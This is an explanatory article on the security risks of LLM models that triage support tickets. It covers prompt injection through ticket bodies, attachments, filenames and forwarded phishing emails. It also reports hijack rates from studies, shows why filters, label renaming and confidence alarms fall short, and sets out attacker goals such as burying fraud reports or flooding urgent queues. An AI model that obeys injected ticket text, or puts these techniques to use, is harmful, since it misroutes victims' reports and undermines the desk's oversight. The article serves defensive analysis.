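# Using LLM chatbots to triage support tickets: security and failure risks when the model has no decision authority

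## What a triage model does and what "no decision authority" means

A support desk receives requests and reports as tickets. Each ticket holds a subject line, a body, the messages that follow, and sometimes attachments. Triage means sorting tickets by subject, urgency and responsible team before anyone resolves them. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 234 papers, divides the work into four tasks: spotting duplicates, rating urgency, classifying the type of problem, and assigning the report. Mozilla alone handles around 300 bug reports a day, and when somebody sorts one badly, teams pass it around until it reaches a person who can deal with it.

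Many desks now give some or all of these jobs to a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM used this way is called a triage model. It reads a ticket and produces labels, a priority, a queue, a summary or a draft reply, while human support agents settle the case. How safe this arrangement is depends on what people and software do with the model's output.

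### The path of one ticket

Suppose a software company's customer submits a support ticket with the subject "Can't log in". The customer complains at length that their password has stopped working, then mentions in the last line an overnight email about a new recovery address they never set. They attach a screenshot of the email. Most of the ticket describes a routine password problem, but the last line describes a probable account theft.

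The ticket system stores the message and passes it to the triage model, along with other information that varies from desk to desk. Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, classifies a new ticket from its subject and the text of the first public comment, according to its *Automatically classifying tickets with intelligent triage*. Administrators can also have the topic and sentiment reassessed when the customer replies. At Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform, the system described in *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows the whole conversation and analyses it again after each new exchange. A desk may add the customer's record and past tickets, so that the model's input includes details such as the client's size or a report of the same fault from the day before.

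For our ticket, the model might return the category "password reset", the priority "normal", the accounts team's queue (the list of tickets waiting for that team), a two-line summary and a draft reply with a reset link. The category and priority go first to downstream rules, which are ordinary automation that acts when a label, priority or status changes. A support agent reads the summary, sometimes before or instead of the ticket. The agent also receives the draft reply, which then goes to the customer with or without edits. Some systems attach a confidence score to each label, and a rule can send tickets below a chosen threshold to a person for sorting.

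"Password reset" would be a poor answer but an unsurprising one. *Ticket routing*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, warns that the model may have trouble finding the primary concern when a customer raises several issues at once, and its sample prompt allows only one category per request. The guide gives advice on building a system and offers little evidence of how well such systems perform, but it shows what people ask of them. The suggested categories run from refunds and shipping questions to suspicious activity reports and critical system failures, and Anthropic adds that urgency, language, customer type and service agreements may all affect where a ticket goes. The guide's proposed targets include at least 95 percent consistency on standard test tickets, at least 80 percent accuracy on unusual ones, and fewer than 10 percent of tickets needing reassignment.

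Eventually the ticket reaches the front of the accounts queue. A support agent reads it to the last line, changes the category and hands the case to the security team. The security team locks the account, restores the old recovery address and closes the ticket. People make every decision about the account, but the model affects when the support agent opens the ticket and what they expect to find in it.

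### Why instructions and ticket text arrive together

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text it starts from is called the prompt. A triage model's prompt must contain both the support desk's instructions, including the list of categories and the required format, and the ticket, which almost anyone with an email address can write.

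Anthropic's sample code shows how triage systems are usually built. A function inserts the ticket's text between two markers in the middle of a long prompt and sends it all to the model as a single message. The model writes its reasoning and then a category, each between its own markers. Ordinary code extracts the category, which can then be used to route the ticket. If the markers are missing, the sample function returns an empty string. Otherwise it returns whatever text it finds between them, without checking it against the permitted categories, so a support desk that builds on the sample has to add that check.

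This differs from older ticket classifiers, which could only pick a team from a fixed list. *TeleDoCTR* (2026), a troubleshooting system for telecommunications, instead puts the ticket in a prompt and has the model generate the name of the responsible team as text.

The markers around the ticket make prompt injection harder, but they can't be relied on to prevent it. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. David C compares language models with databases. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can guarantee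 that it never runs a customer's surname as a command. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. In David C's view, it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection.

A support desk that gives the model's output influence over how tickets are handled also gives some of that influence to the people who write them, whether or not they are attackers. Liu and colleagues found that customers who exaggerated a problem's impact could cause an unwarranted escalation, while a bland account of a serious fault could lead the system to overlook it.

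### Authority, permission and influence

"The model has no decision authority" describes one property of a triage system, but people easily take it to describe three.

Decision authority is the power to decide what happens to a ticket or a customer without a person's confirmation. In our example, the company's policy gives the model no such authority. Only the security team may lock the account or change its recovery address.

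A model's permissions are the actions its credentials and tools technically allow, regardless of its assigned role. To set a ticket's priority to "normal", the software around the model has to log in to the ticket system with an account. If an administrator gives that account the same rights as a support agent, it can also open customer records, send replies and close tickets. The ticket system will carry out these actions on request, even though nobody intended the model to take them and policy forbids it. In a real case, the compromised triage bot of Cline, a coding tool, had permissions that went beyond its sorting role.

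Influence is how much the model's output changes what people or other software then do. The label "password reset" put the ticket in the accounts queue, and if the summary left out the recovery address, it led a support agent to expect a two-minute job. A model can have this kind of influence without authority or excess permissions, even when every component works as its makers intended.

Papers draw these distinctions differently, and the same word can mean different things in different papers. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) use "permission" for what an organisation authorises, which is closer to decision authority as used here, and contrast it with the system's technical abilities. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) separates authority, meaning which decisions an AI agent (software that acts through tools) may make, from autonomy, meaning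 how independently it carries them out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with much larger dangers but comes closest to the three-way distinction. It points out that a system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, or may influence the person who has the right to decide, so an assessment has to cover what the system can actually cause.

Influence is the easiest of the three to leave out. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, by OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, lists three root causes of damaging actions by LLM systems: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. None of these covers a support agent who trusts a bad summary. Zheng and colleagues do recognize the problem, writing that an AI agent restricted to advice "can indirectly degrade human decisions".

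### Four levels of authority

Support desks give their models very different amounts of authority, and it is useful to number the steps.

1. The model suggests. A support agent sees a proposed category, priority, summary or reply and chooses whether to use it.
2. The model writes fields, such as category and priority, and routing follows them automatically.
3. The model closes tickets or replies to customers without a person's confirmation.
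4. The model acts on accounts or money: it resets a password, changes an address, grants a refund.

"No decision authority" usually means levels 1 and 2, and a single setting can separate them. Salesforce's *Turn on Einstein Classification Apps* describes a predictive model that learns from closed cases. Salesforce does not present it as an LLM, but a desk with an LLM faces the same choice. At the lowest setting, support agents see the three likeliest values for a field. At the next, the best value is already selected, and the support agent confirms and saves it. A further setting, which takes effect immediately, saves the value without review and triggers any routing rules the desk has set up. Salesforce sensibly requires a higher confidence threshold for saving a value than for preselecting it.

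The border between levels 2 and 3 is harder to see, because a desk can cross it without changing the model. For questions about refunds or cancelled subscriptions, Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows* advises administrators to pick a topic, choose a confidence level they are comfortable with, and create a rule that sends the customer a link to the right page. The rule also sets the ticket to "Solved", although the customer can still write back. The model still only writes a topic, but the customer receives an answer and a closed ticket with no person involved. The same guide describes a rule that forwards requests for a new email address to an outside team, which then processes them. If the company later replaced that team with a script, the topic label would trigger account changes, and the desk would be at level 4. The level therefore depends on both the model and the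 rules, and somebody has to reassess it each time a colleague adds a rule.

Level 2 does not fit clearly into published scales of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank systems by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a level for systems that analyse and recommend but cannot cause a consequential effect. A suggested priority fits that level, but a priority that reorders a queue fits only if waiting has no consequences. On the scale of Zheng and colleagues, level 2 goes beyond decision support, in which people carry out every action. It is closer to the next step, where software acts under supervision and a person can undo the result. Support agents can correct a wrong label in Zendesk's product, but they cannot recover the hours the ticket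 spent in the wrong place.

Those hours matter because level 2 already determines who is served first. When a ticket arrives in Zendesk's routing system, the downstream rules run first. The system then places the ticket in a queue sorted by priority (on plans that include this feature) and then by time. Oracle's *In what order are requests are assigned?* describes nearly the same order for another help-desk product, with the highest severity first and then the longest wait. With this ordering, our nine o'clock ticket labeled "normal" waits behind every urgent ticket that comes in before a support agent reaches it, including one from four in the afternoon. The choice of queue can matter even more than priority, because Zendesk serves tickets in a desk's custom queues before those in the standard queue, regardless of priority. No person confirmed that the customer with the stolen account should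 wait, so in that narrow sense the model decided it.

### An example desk

Some figures make the effect easier to follow. The desk below is invented and serves only as an illustration.

A support desk receives 1,000 tickets a day, of which 10 are truly urgent. Its triage model flags urgent tickets for a special team that can handle 80 a day. The model catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, which is 49.5 tickets on an average day. The team therefore receives about 58.5 flagged tickets a day and can attend to all of them that day. About 15 percent of them are truly urgent.

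When only ten tickets in 1,000 are urgent, overall accuracy barely reflects how many of them the model misses, so a desk has to count those misses separately. The model's urgent flag is correct on 949.5 tickets in 1,000, or about 95 percent, which would meet the industry benchmarks of 90 to 95 percent that Anthropic mentions for routing accuracy. A model that never flagged anything would be correct on 990 tickets and miss all ten urgent ones.

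The example model misses one urgent ticket a day. At level 1, a support agent still sorts that ticket and may notice that the model's suggestion is wrong. At level 2, the ticket goes straight into the ordinary queue with about 940 others, and its position there gives no one a reason to open it sooner.

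## How text in a ticket can change the model's answer

The model at the hypothetical support desk missed one urgent ticket a day even though nobody was trying to mislead it. Anyone who can submit a ticket can try to cause such an error on purpose.

### From a stranger's words to a label

When the model has to name a category for the earlier ticket with the subject "Can't log in", it gives every possible next token a probability. If the software allows only the desk's own categories, this amounts to one probability per label, and these add up to 1. The model might give 0.85 to "password reset", 0.12 to "account security" and 0.03 to all other labels combined. The software then files the ticket under the label with the highest probability.

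All the text in the prompt affects those probabilities. If the customer had opened with the strange recovery address instead of ending with it, "account security" might have had the highest probability. An injected sentence works in the same way. Suppose the ticket contains a line written like an internal note, claiming that staff have already filed the case under "billing". The claim is false and the customer wrote it, but the model has no reliable way to tell it from a real note, so the probability of "billing" goes up. If "billing" becomes the most probable answer, the attacker has achieved a hijack, an injection that changes the model's answer to the one the attacker chose.

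The surrounding software accepts the answer because "billing" is on the list of permitted categories. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ranked but Not Stopped* that rejecting answers outside the list cannot catch an attack that returns a valid label. The check is still worth adding, which Anthropic's sample code leaves to the desk, but it only stops malformed answers.

A model's safety training gives little protection against prompt injection. *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an attempt to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection overrides the application's instructions, and the attacker may ask only for something harmless that no developer trains a model to refuse, such as the word "billing".

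The same survey separates direct injection, where the attacker writes the user's message to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker's text is in material the model processes, such as an email or a web page. A ticket has features of both. The customer writes it, but the support desk is the model's user, and code like Anthropic's sample pastes the ticket into the desk's own message. Going by the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, text quoted inside a user's message should have no more authority over the model than an uploaded file, which is none. That is a training goal, and prompt injection occurs when the model fails to meet it.

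### Where outside text enters

The ticket body is the obvious place to put injected text, but a triage model may read much more than that.

| Place | How outside text gets there | Why people overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The customer types it | It is short and looks like a title |
| Body | The customer types or pastes it | Support agents skim long messages |
| Quoted thread | The mail program copies earlier messages, including those from third parties | Many ticket systems fold it away |
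| Attachment | Software extracts the file's text for the model | Extraction also picks up white or tiny text that a human reader cannot see |
| Image | The model reads the words in a screenshot | A filter that checks only typed text never receives them |
| Form field | The customer fills in a name, company or order number | People think of it as data |
| Machine-generated error message | Monitoring software copies a file name or web request into an alert | The company's own software appears to have written it |

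Hiding text in attachments is an established trick. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a set of injection tests on long documents, cites news reports of researchers who hid instructions in their manuscripts to get better ratings from AI reviewers. Error messages are a less obvious route, because the attacker doesn't have to contact the support desk. If a website fails to process an upload and the monitoring software opens a ticket that includes the file's name, whoever named the file has written part of the prompt.

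Which of these places matter depends on what the desk gives the model. In Zendesk, a later reply matters only if an administrator has turned on reassessment, whereas in TickIt every new reply can change the result. Position can matter too, since Liu, Jia and colleagues found that injected text worked more often in the middle or at the end of a long document than at the start, especially in email threads and code reviews. In a ticket, the quoted thread and the attachments usually come after the customer's message.

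### How often it works on classifiers

Yao and colleagues ran the closest published test to triage. Models had to sort 200 news articles into world news, sports, business, or science and technology. For each article, the researchers picked one of the three wrong topics at random as the attacker's goal. They wrote five kinds of injected text, including a direct order, a false note about the editors' decision, and a metadata tag, and placed each kind before the article, after it, or in a separate notes field. They sent all 15 attacked versions of each article to five systems, two running locally and three accessed through a provider's API.

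Depending on the system, 15 to 54 percent of eligible calls ended in a hijack. A call is one version of an article sent to one system, and it is eligible if the system did not choose the attacker's topic for the clean article. Without injected text, the same systems sorted 78 to 90 percent of the articles correctly. In one example, a model gave "sports" a probability of 1.00 for a clean article, but gave "world" 0.80 for the same article with the false editors' note added.

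These were news articles rather than tickets, and no prompt told the models to ignore instructions in the input, as a careful support desk's prompt would. The models also answered immediately, whereas a triage model built like Anthropic's sample writes out its reasoning before naming a category, which could make it more or less resistant to such instructions.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports a higher figure for industrial paperwork. Five models turned source documents into structured records, such as work orders, hazard summaries and customs classifications. Injected instructions succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1 percent). The rate varied widely between models, so the average depends heavily on which ones were tested. Injections succeeded in 84 to 90 percent of trials with three small open models, 55.8 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 10.7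 percent with a Claude Sonnet model, for which the paper gives two different version numbers.

In their trials, injections inside the source document, where a ticket's text would be, succeeded 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 73.2 percent for those added to the end of the prompt. Telling the model to replace a true statement with a false one was the most successful approach on every task. It worked in 45 percent of trials on the Claude model and in all of them on GPT-4o. Telling the model to ignore its original instructions was the least successful approach overall, at 47.7 percent, and never worked on Claude.

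The other two studies had similar results. Yao and colleagues found that an order to ignore all earlier instructions succeeded less often than the false editors' note on four of their five systems. In the email tests of Liu, Jia and colleagues, five well-known kinds of injection each succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but text that posed as a message from an authority succeeded 68 percent of the time. Such text still succeeded in 61 percent of cases on the newer GPT-5.6, averaged over four types of document. The attacker's preferred result appeared in only 8 percent of cases without an attack.

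Watson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a false correction looks like normal use. This is a particular problem for support desks, because customers constantly tell them that something in the record is wrong, or that a colleague has already promised to send the case to a certain team. Some of these statements are true, and the ticket alone doesn't show which.

### Prompt wording and renamed labels

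The easiest defence is to change the prompt. A support desk can warn the model to ignore any instructions in the ticket, put markers around the ticket, or repeat the real instructions after it. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested all three on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found almost no benefit. On their long documents, an attack that combined several techniques succeeded 98 percent of the time with either no defence or the warning, and 96 percent of the time with either markers or repeated instructions.

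The three measures also did little on older tests with short inputs, so input length doesn't explain this result. With a warning, the success rate fell from 67 to 59 percent on one of these tests, stayed at 61 percent on another, and fell from 28 to 27 percent on a third. A warning may have more effect on larger models, but the lack of one is probably not the main reason the hijacks worked in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

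Another idea is to rename the labels. If the injected text asks for "negative" but the model is only allowed to answer "good" or "bad", the request no longer matches either label. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, tested this on 200 film reviews with nine model configurations and eight pairs of substitute labels. A few examples in the prompt showed the model which substitute label to use for each kind of review, and software translated the answers back to the original labels. Every review ended with an instruction to choose the wrong class, using that class's original name.

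In seven of the nine configurations, at least one substitute pair gave higher accuracy than the original labels under the same attack. However, Li and Shan picked the best pair after seeing the results, and a support desk would have to choose beforehand. The average of the four pairs with some connection to sentiment, such as "happy" and "sad", beat the original labels in only three configurations. GPT-5's accuracy was 49.4 percent with the original labels, and guessing would have given about 50 percent. Its accuracy rose to 61.1 percent with "happy" and "sad" but fell to 1.9 percent with a pair of punctuation symbols.

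Even the gains are hard to interpret. Let *C* be a model's accuracy on clean reviews with a given set of labels, *A* its accuracy on attacked reviews, and *L* = *C* − *A* the loss due to the attack. Then

*A*(new) − *A*(old) = [*C*(new) − *C*(old)] + [*L*(old) − *L*(new)].

The first bracket shows whether the new labels make the task easier or harder in general, and only the second shows whether they protect against injection. Li and Shan have no results for clean reviews under matching conditions, so they know the left side but neither bracket. GPT-5's improvement of nearly 12 points might come entirely from labels that suit film reviews better.

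They also did not test an attacker who knows the new names. At a support desk, a customer could learn these names from an automatic reply or a status page that shows the category. An attacker may not need the names, since a false statement about the case can push the model towards a label without naming it.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter reads the ticket before the model does and blocks or flags anything that looks like an injection. It can't rely on a list of forbidden texts because there are too many possibilities. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens. But successful attacks usually combine several strategies from a fairly small set, such as false authority and disguised text, and a filter can learn to recognize these. An attacker can then try to get past the filter by rewording an attack that uses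 the same strategies.

The second difficulty is that legitimate tickets often contain instructions, such as "Please treat this as urgent", "ignore my last email" and "forward this to your billing team". A filter strict enough to catch an attacker who writes like this will also flag many legitimate tickets.

Liu, Jia and colleagues tried nine filters on long email threads. Four flagged 77 to 100 percent of the honest threads. Another four flagged almost no honest threads but missed 85 to 100 percent of the attacks. The ninth flagged 43 percent of the honest threads and missed 21 percent of the attacks. At the example desk, which gets 1,000 tickets a day, that filter would hold up about 430 honest tickets. Most tickets are much shorter than these threads, and short text is easier to filter, so the results are most relevant to tickets with a long history or a large attachment.

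Removing the suspicious passage worked better than only changing the prompt. A method that finds and deletes the injected passage before the model reads the rest cut the attack success rate on the same email task from 97 to 45 percent. Attacks on a version of Llama trained to resist injections succeeded 40 percent of the time. On the older short tests, attacks had almost never succeeded against either defense. Liu, Jia and colleagues report both 97 and 70 percent for the undefended email task, with what they describe as the same model and attack, so the exact size of these improvements is uncertain.

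Developers can also build filters into their products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety test report from July 2026, describes probes that inspect outside material before the model acts on it. In coding tests, the probes reduced the share of successful attacks from 0.56 to 0.18 percent. The comparison does not show how many honest texts the probes flagged, which a support desk would also need to know.

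### Why a confidence alarm lets hijacks through

Some systems give a confidence score with each label, which seems like a natural way to detect injected text. If the text has to pull the answer away from the correct label, the score should still show some doubt.

Yao and colleagues tested this idea on new articles with the false editors' note at the end. They used 100 separate clean articles to set a confidence threshold, so that at most 5 percent of clean answers would fall below it and set off the alarm. On the three systems they reached through an API, 51 to 70 percent of hijacked answers stayed above the threshold, so the alarm missed them.

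| System | Eligible calls hijacked | Hijacks the alarm missed | Eligible calls hijacked with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 14% |

The alarm did worse on the two local systems, where it missed 87 to 97 percent. The figures for the individual API systems have very wide margins of error, but three more runs on the same systems gave a similar range, 42 to 76 percent. Text written to get past the alarm did so almost every time. A second model that read the same article also nearly always chose the attacker's topic.

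As originally expected, a hijacked answer on the API systems usually had lower confidence than a clean one, in 80 to 91 percent of comparisons. The confidence alarm still fails because of where the threshold has to be set.

Suppose a model sorts 100 honest tickets. Its confidence is at least 0.97 on 90 of them, between 0.80 and 0.97 on three, between 0.70 and 0.80 on three, and below 0.70 on four. A hijacked answer with a confidence of 0.80 ranks below 93 of the 100 honest answers, so it is easy to spot in a ranking. But if the alarm may flag at most five honest tickets, its threshold has to be about 0.70, where only the most difficult tickets fall, and the hijacked answer passes easily. In the experiment, the thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.70. The desk could raise its threshold to just above 0.80, but people would then check seven honest tickets in a hundred instead of four, and a hijacked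 answer at 0.90 would still get through.

At the example desk, an alarm set at the 5 percent limit would send up to 50 legitimate tickets a day to a support agent. If one more ticket contained a successful plain note, the alarm would catch it 30 to 49 percent of the time, based on results from the API systems. Real attacks would therefore be very rare among the tickets the agent checks, even if someone attacked the desk every day.

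Low confidence may be an even weaker sign of a hijack in support tickets, because support categories overlap more than news topics do. Yao and colleagues repeated the ranking part of their test with questions from Yahoo Answers in four categories that are easy to confuse, such as health and family. The models sorted only 71 to 77.5 percent of the clean questions correctly, and low confidence separated hijacks from clean answers better than chance on just two of the five systems. "Password reset" and "account security" are at least as easy to confuse. The threshold may still be useful for ordinary mistakes, depending on how well the model is calibrated on honest tickets (see the section on misrouting without an attacker).

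### Current models, with one attempt and with many

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts the attacker gets. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reported in August 2026 that injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent of the time with a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures, and 33.6 percent for ten attempts.

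According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security, collected attacks from a public competition, selected those that had worked on several models, and measured how often they succeeded after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The card shows the results in two charts, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. Exame calls the attacks indirect, but the card's text does not confirm which chart the 4.7 and 63 percent come from. Anthropic has since retired this test because its later models scored at or near the maximum.

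The measured chance of at least one success rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63 percent with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, it would have reached about 99 percent (1 − 0.953^100). It was much lower because nearly all attempts fail on some tasks, while on others an early attempt succeeds, so after one failure, another is more likely.

The card for Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks meant to make a model leak private data, delete files or move money. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, cover the model operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. All the rows below show the effect of repetition, but only the last two can be used to compare models, because only they come from the same test.

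| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

Anthropic ran the comparison in the last two rows, and its own model came out ahead. Gray Swan has since launched a tracker, in December 2026, and two Google models did best in it, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*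 reports a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A support desk that runs an open model on its own servers, perhaps to keep customer data in-house, may therefore face far more injection risk than one that uses a leading closed model.

OpenAI's figures for resistance to prompt injection depend heavily on how the text reaches the model. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones, so nearly 3 in 100 indirect injections succeeded, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for GPT-5.6. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a support desk because a ticket is material for the model to process.

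A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can also mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) notes that the company's latest models already scored close to the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests, and describes a model that OpenAI trained to find new attacks. Anthropic gives a similar warning in the Opus 5 card and adds tests with an attacker that improves through practice. This attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks and succeeded at least once on 13 tasks, or on 4 with the probes switched on. It had practised on the same tasks against older models, an advantage outsiders rarely have.

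None of these figures measures how easily a ticket can change a label. The tests measure whether a model will leak data or transfer money, which are requests a well-trained model can recognize as suspicious. Assigning a wrong category is a much smaller request. The false editors' note hijacked gpt-6-luna, a commercial model from 2026, on 60 percent of eligible calls, although nobody had tuned the note to that model. Differences in the models and prompts may explain some of the gap between that rate and the other figures, but a support desk can only learn its own hijack rate by testing its own prompt with its own labels.

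The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the desk. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. A public ticket form weakens both protections. Sending another ticket is free, and a few strange ones among 1,000 a day may go unnoticed. The sender can also learn whether the last attempt worked from an automatic reply that names the category or the responsible team. A desk can leave that information out of its replies and limit how many tickets one sender can open in a day.

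## What an attacker gains from a wrong label

A fixed list of labels limits an attacker to putting a valid label on the wrong ticket, but it doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 120 synthetic log entries that recorded attacks on a computer network. They added a false claim of authority to each entry, such as a note from the security team calling it harmless. With a bare prompt, the model labeled 68 percent of the attacks benign. A prompt that described the log fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15 percent. With the same prompt and answers restricted to three labels, the figure was 33 percent. They tested only one small, older model, so other models may not show the same increase.

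The value of a wrong label depends on what people and software do with the ticket next.

| Wrong label | Who benefits | What must happen next | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority too high | A customer who wants faster service | Other customers must be waiting for the same team | The support agent who opens the ticket |
| Fraud or security report marked as routine | The thief using the account | The thief must finish before anyone reads the report | The customer, if they ask again |
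| Queue of a team with weaker identity checks | An impostor | A support agent on that team must grant the request | That agent, or later the real customer |
| False duplicate or spam mark | Someone the ticket complains about | A person or a rule must close or hide the ticket unread | Perhaps only the sender, who gets no answer |
| Many false urgent labels | A thief who needs time, or someone with a grudge | The urgent team must run short of time | The urgent team, from the number of tickets |

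### Moving ahead of other customers

At a level 2 desk, routing follows the model's labels automatically, so a ticket wrongly labeled high priority moves forward without anyone making another mistake.

Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, measured this kind of queue-jumping on the servers that run language models. Some servers predict how long each answer will be and start with the shortest. The researchers added 20 tokens to some requests to make the server underestimate the length of the answers, and those requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average. In one series of tests with 25 requests at a time, the five altered requests moved forward by almost four places each, so the other 20 lost about one place each on average, which few users would notice. But the worst-affected 5 percent of unaltered requests took at least 1.4 times as long as before.

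Unlike a customer, these attackers had full access to the model while they prepared their text. Their text also made the answers they received worse. On one model, the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer fell from 84 to 23 percent. A customer who jumps a support queue avoids this loss of quality because a person handles the ticket.

The support agent who opens the ticket may see that it isn't urgent but has little reason to suspect an attack. At the example desk, the urgent team already receives about 50 wrongly flagged tickets a day.

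### Burying somebody else's report

A thief who wants to keep a fraud report from getting attention has to influence a ticket that the victim writes, for example through an email that the victim forwards. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe real phishing emails with a second message aimed at AI security scanners. The attackers had put this message in small grey text below a fake document link and a long blank space, and made it look like information from the recipient's browser. If a recipient reports such an email by forwarding it to a support desk, the triage model reads that text too.

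Scholten and Filar work for Sublime, an email security vendor, and report that its product caught the emails. They give no example of the text fooling a scanner. Their post is good evidence that criminals try to get a "harmless" label, but not that they succeed.

A model can mislabel real reports even when an attacker has planted no text to mislead it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the security monitoring of a very large company, with a language model that could close alerts it judged benign. The model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it saw, but it also left analysts with no alert about 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. It dismissed more attacks when the attackers had written false explanations into the logs. A level 2 triage model can't close a ticket, so a wrong label usually delays a report instead of removing it, but a delay of a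 few hours may give a thief enough time to empty an account.

A false duplicate or spam mark can do more damage than a low priority, because a low-priority ticket still reaches the front of its queue eventually. If a downstream rule closes duplicates or hides spam, no support agent may ever open the ticket. An attacker might not need to put any text in the victim's ticket. They could report a similar but harmless problem first, so that the victim's later report looks like a repeat. The victim might notice that nobody has replied, unless the attacker also controls their mailbox and can answer in their place.

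### Reaching a team with weaker checks

Support teams often confirm a customer's identity in different ways. Suppose the security team asks for an identity document before it changes a recovery address, while the billing team asks only for a recent order number. An impostor who has the order number but no document would want the ticket to go to the billing team.

Sending the ticket to the billing queue helps the attacker only if the billing team can change the recovery address itself or passes the ticket on without making clear that nobody has checked the sender's identity. A security agent who receives the ticket from billing may assume that billing has already done the check. The support desk can prevent this by tying the check to the requested change, so that a new recovery address requires the same proof of identity whichever team handles the ticket.

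*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested 100 scripts in which customers pressed support chatbots for concessions they weren't entitled to. The scripts succeeded about 56 percent of the time in airline support, but only 2 to 6 percent of the time in housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. A triage model that only assigns labels can't grant a concession, so an attacker still has to convince a person, but the label affects which person handles the ticket.

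That person may see nothing unusual. *Suspecting a ticket to be malicious*, a page in GitLab's staff handbook, lists warning signs such as requests to run a script or turn off security monitoring, and tells staff to contact the security team without revealing their suspicion to the customer. This is good advice for obviously dangerous requests, but a request for a new email address looks like many honest ones.

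### Filling the urgent queue

An attacker can also delay a report without touching it, by sending many false urgent tickets to the team that would handle it. A simple queueing formula shows how much this could matter at the example desk. If λ is the average number of tickets that arrive in a day and μ is the average number the team can handle, the mean wait in days before work on a ticket begins is

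*W* = (λ/μ)/(μ − λ).

The model at the example desk flags about 58.5 tickets a day, and the urgent team can handle 80, so the wait is 0.731/21.5 = 0.034 days, or about 49 minutes. If an attacker adds 20 false urgent tickets a day, λ rises to 78.5 and the wait becomes 0.981/1.5 = 0.654 days, or about 15.7 hours. Those 20 tickets add only 2 percent to the desk's 1,000 daily tickets but use up 93 percent of the urgent team's spare capacity.

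The formula treats the team as a single worker who is always on duty. The last column of the table uses the corresponding formula for eight people who can each handle ten tickets a day.

| False urgent tickets a day | Mean wait, one worker | Mean wait, eight people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 10 | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 15 | 3.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 15.7 hours | 15.0 hours |

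With eight people, someone is more likely to be free when a new ticket arrives, so the wait is much shorter on normal days. This advantage nearly disappears when all eight are almost always busy. At 22 false tickets a day, more work arrives than the team can do, and the queue grows for as long as the false tickets keep coming at that rate.

Both columns assume that tickets arrive at random around the clock, that handling times vary at random, and that the team works in order of arrival. They also assume a steady state, meaning the flood has lasted long enough for the average wait to settle. With so little spare capacity, a standard measure of the settling time, 1/(√μ − √λ)², is about 141 days, so the average wait during the first week would be well below 15.7 hours.

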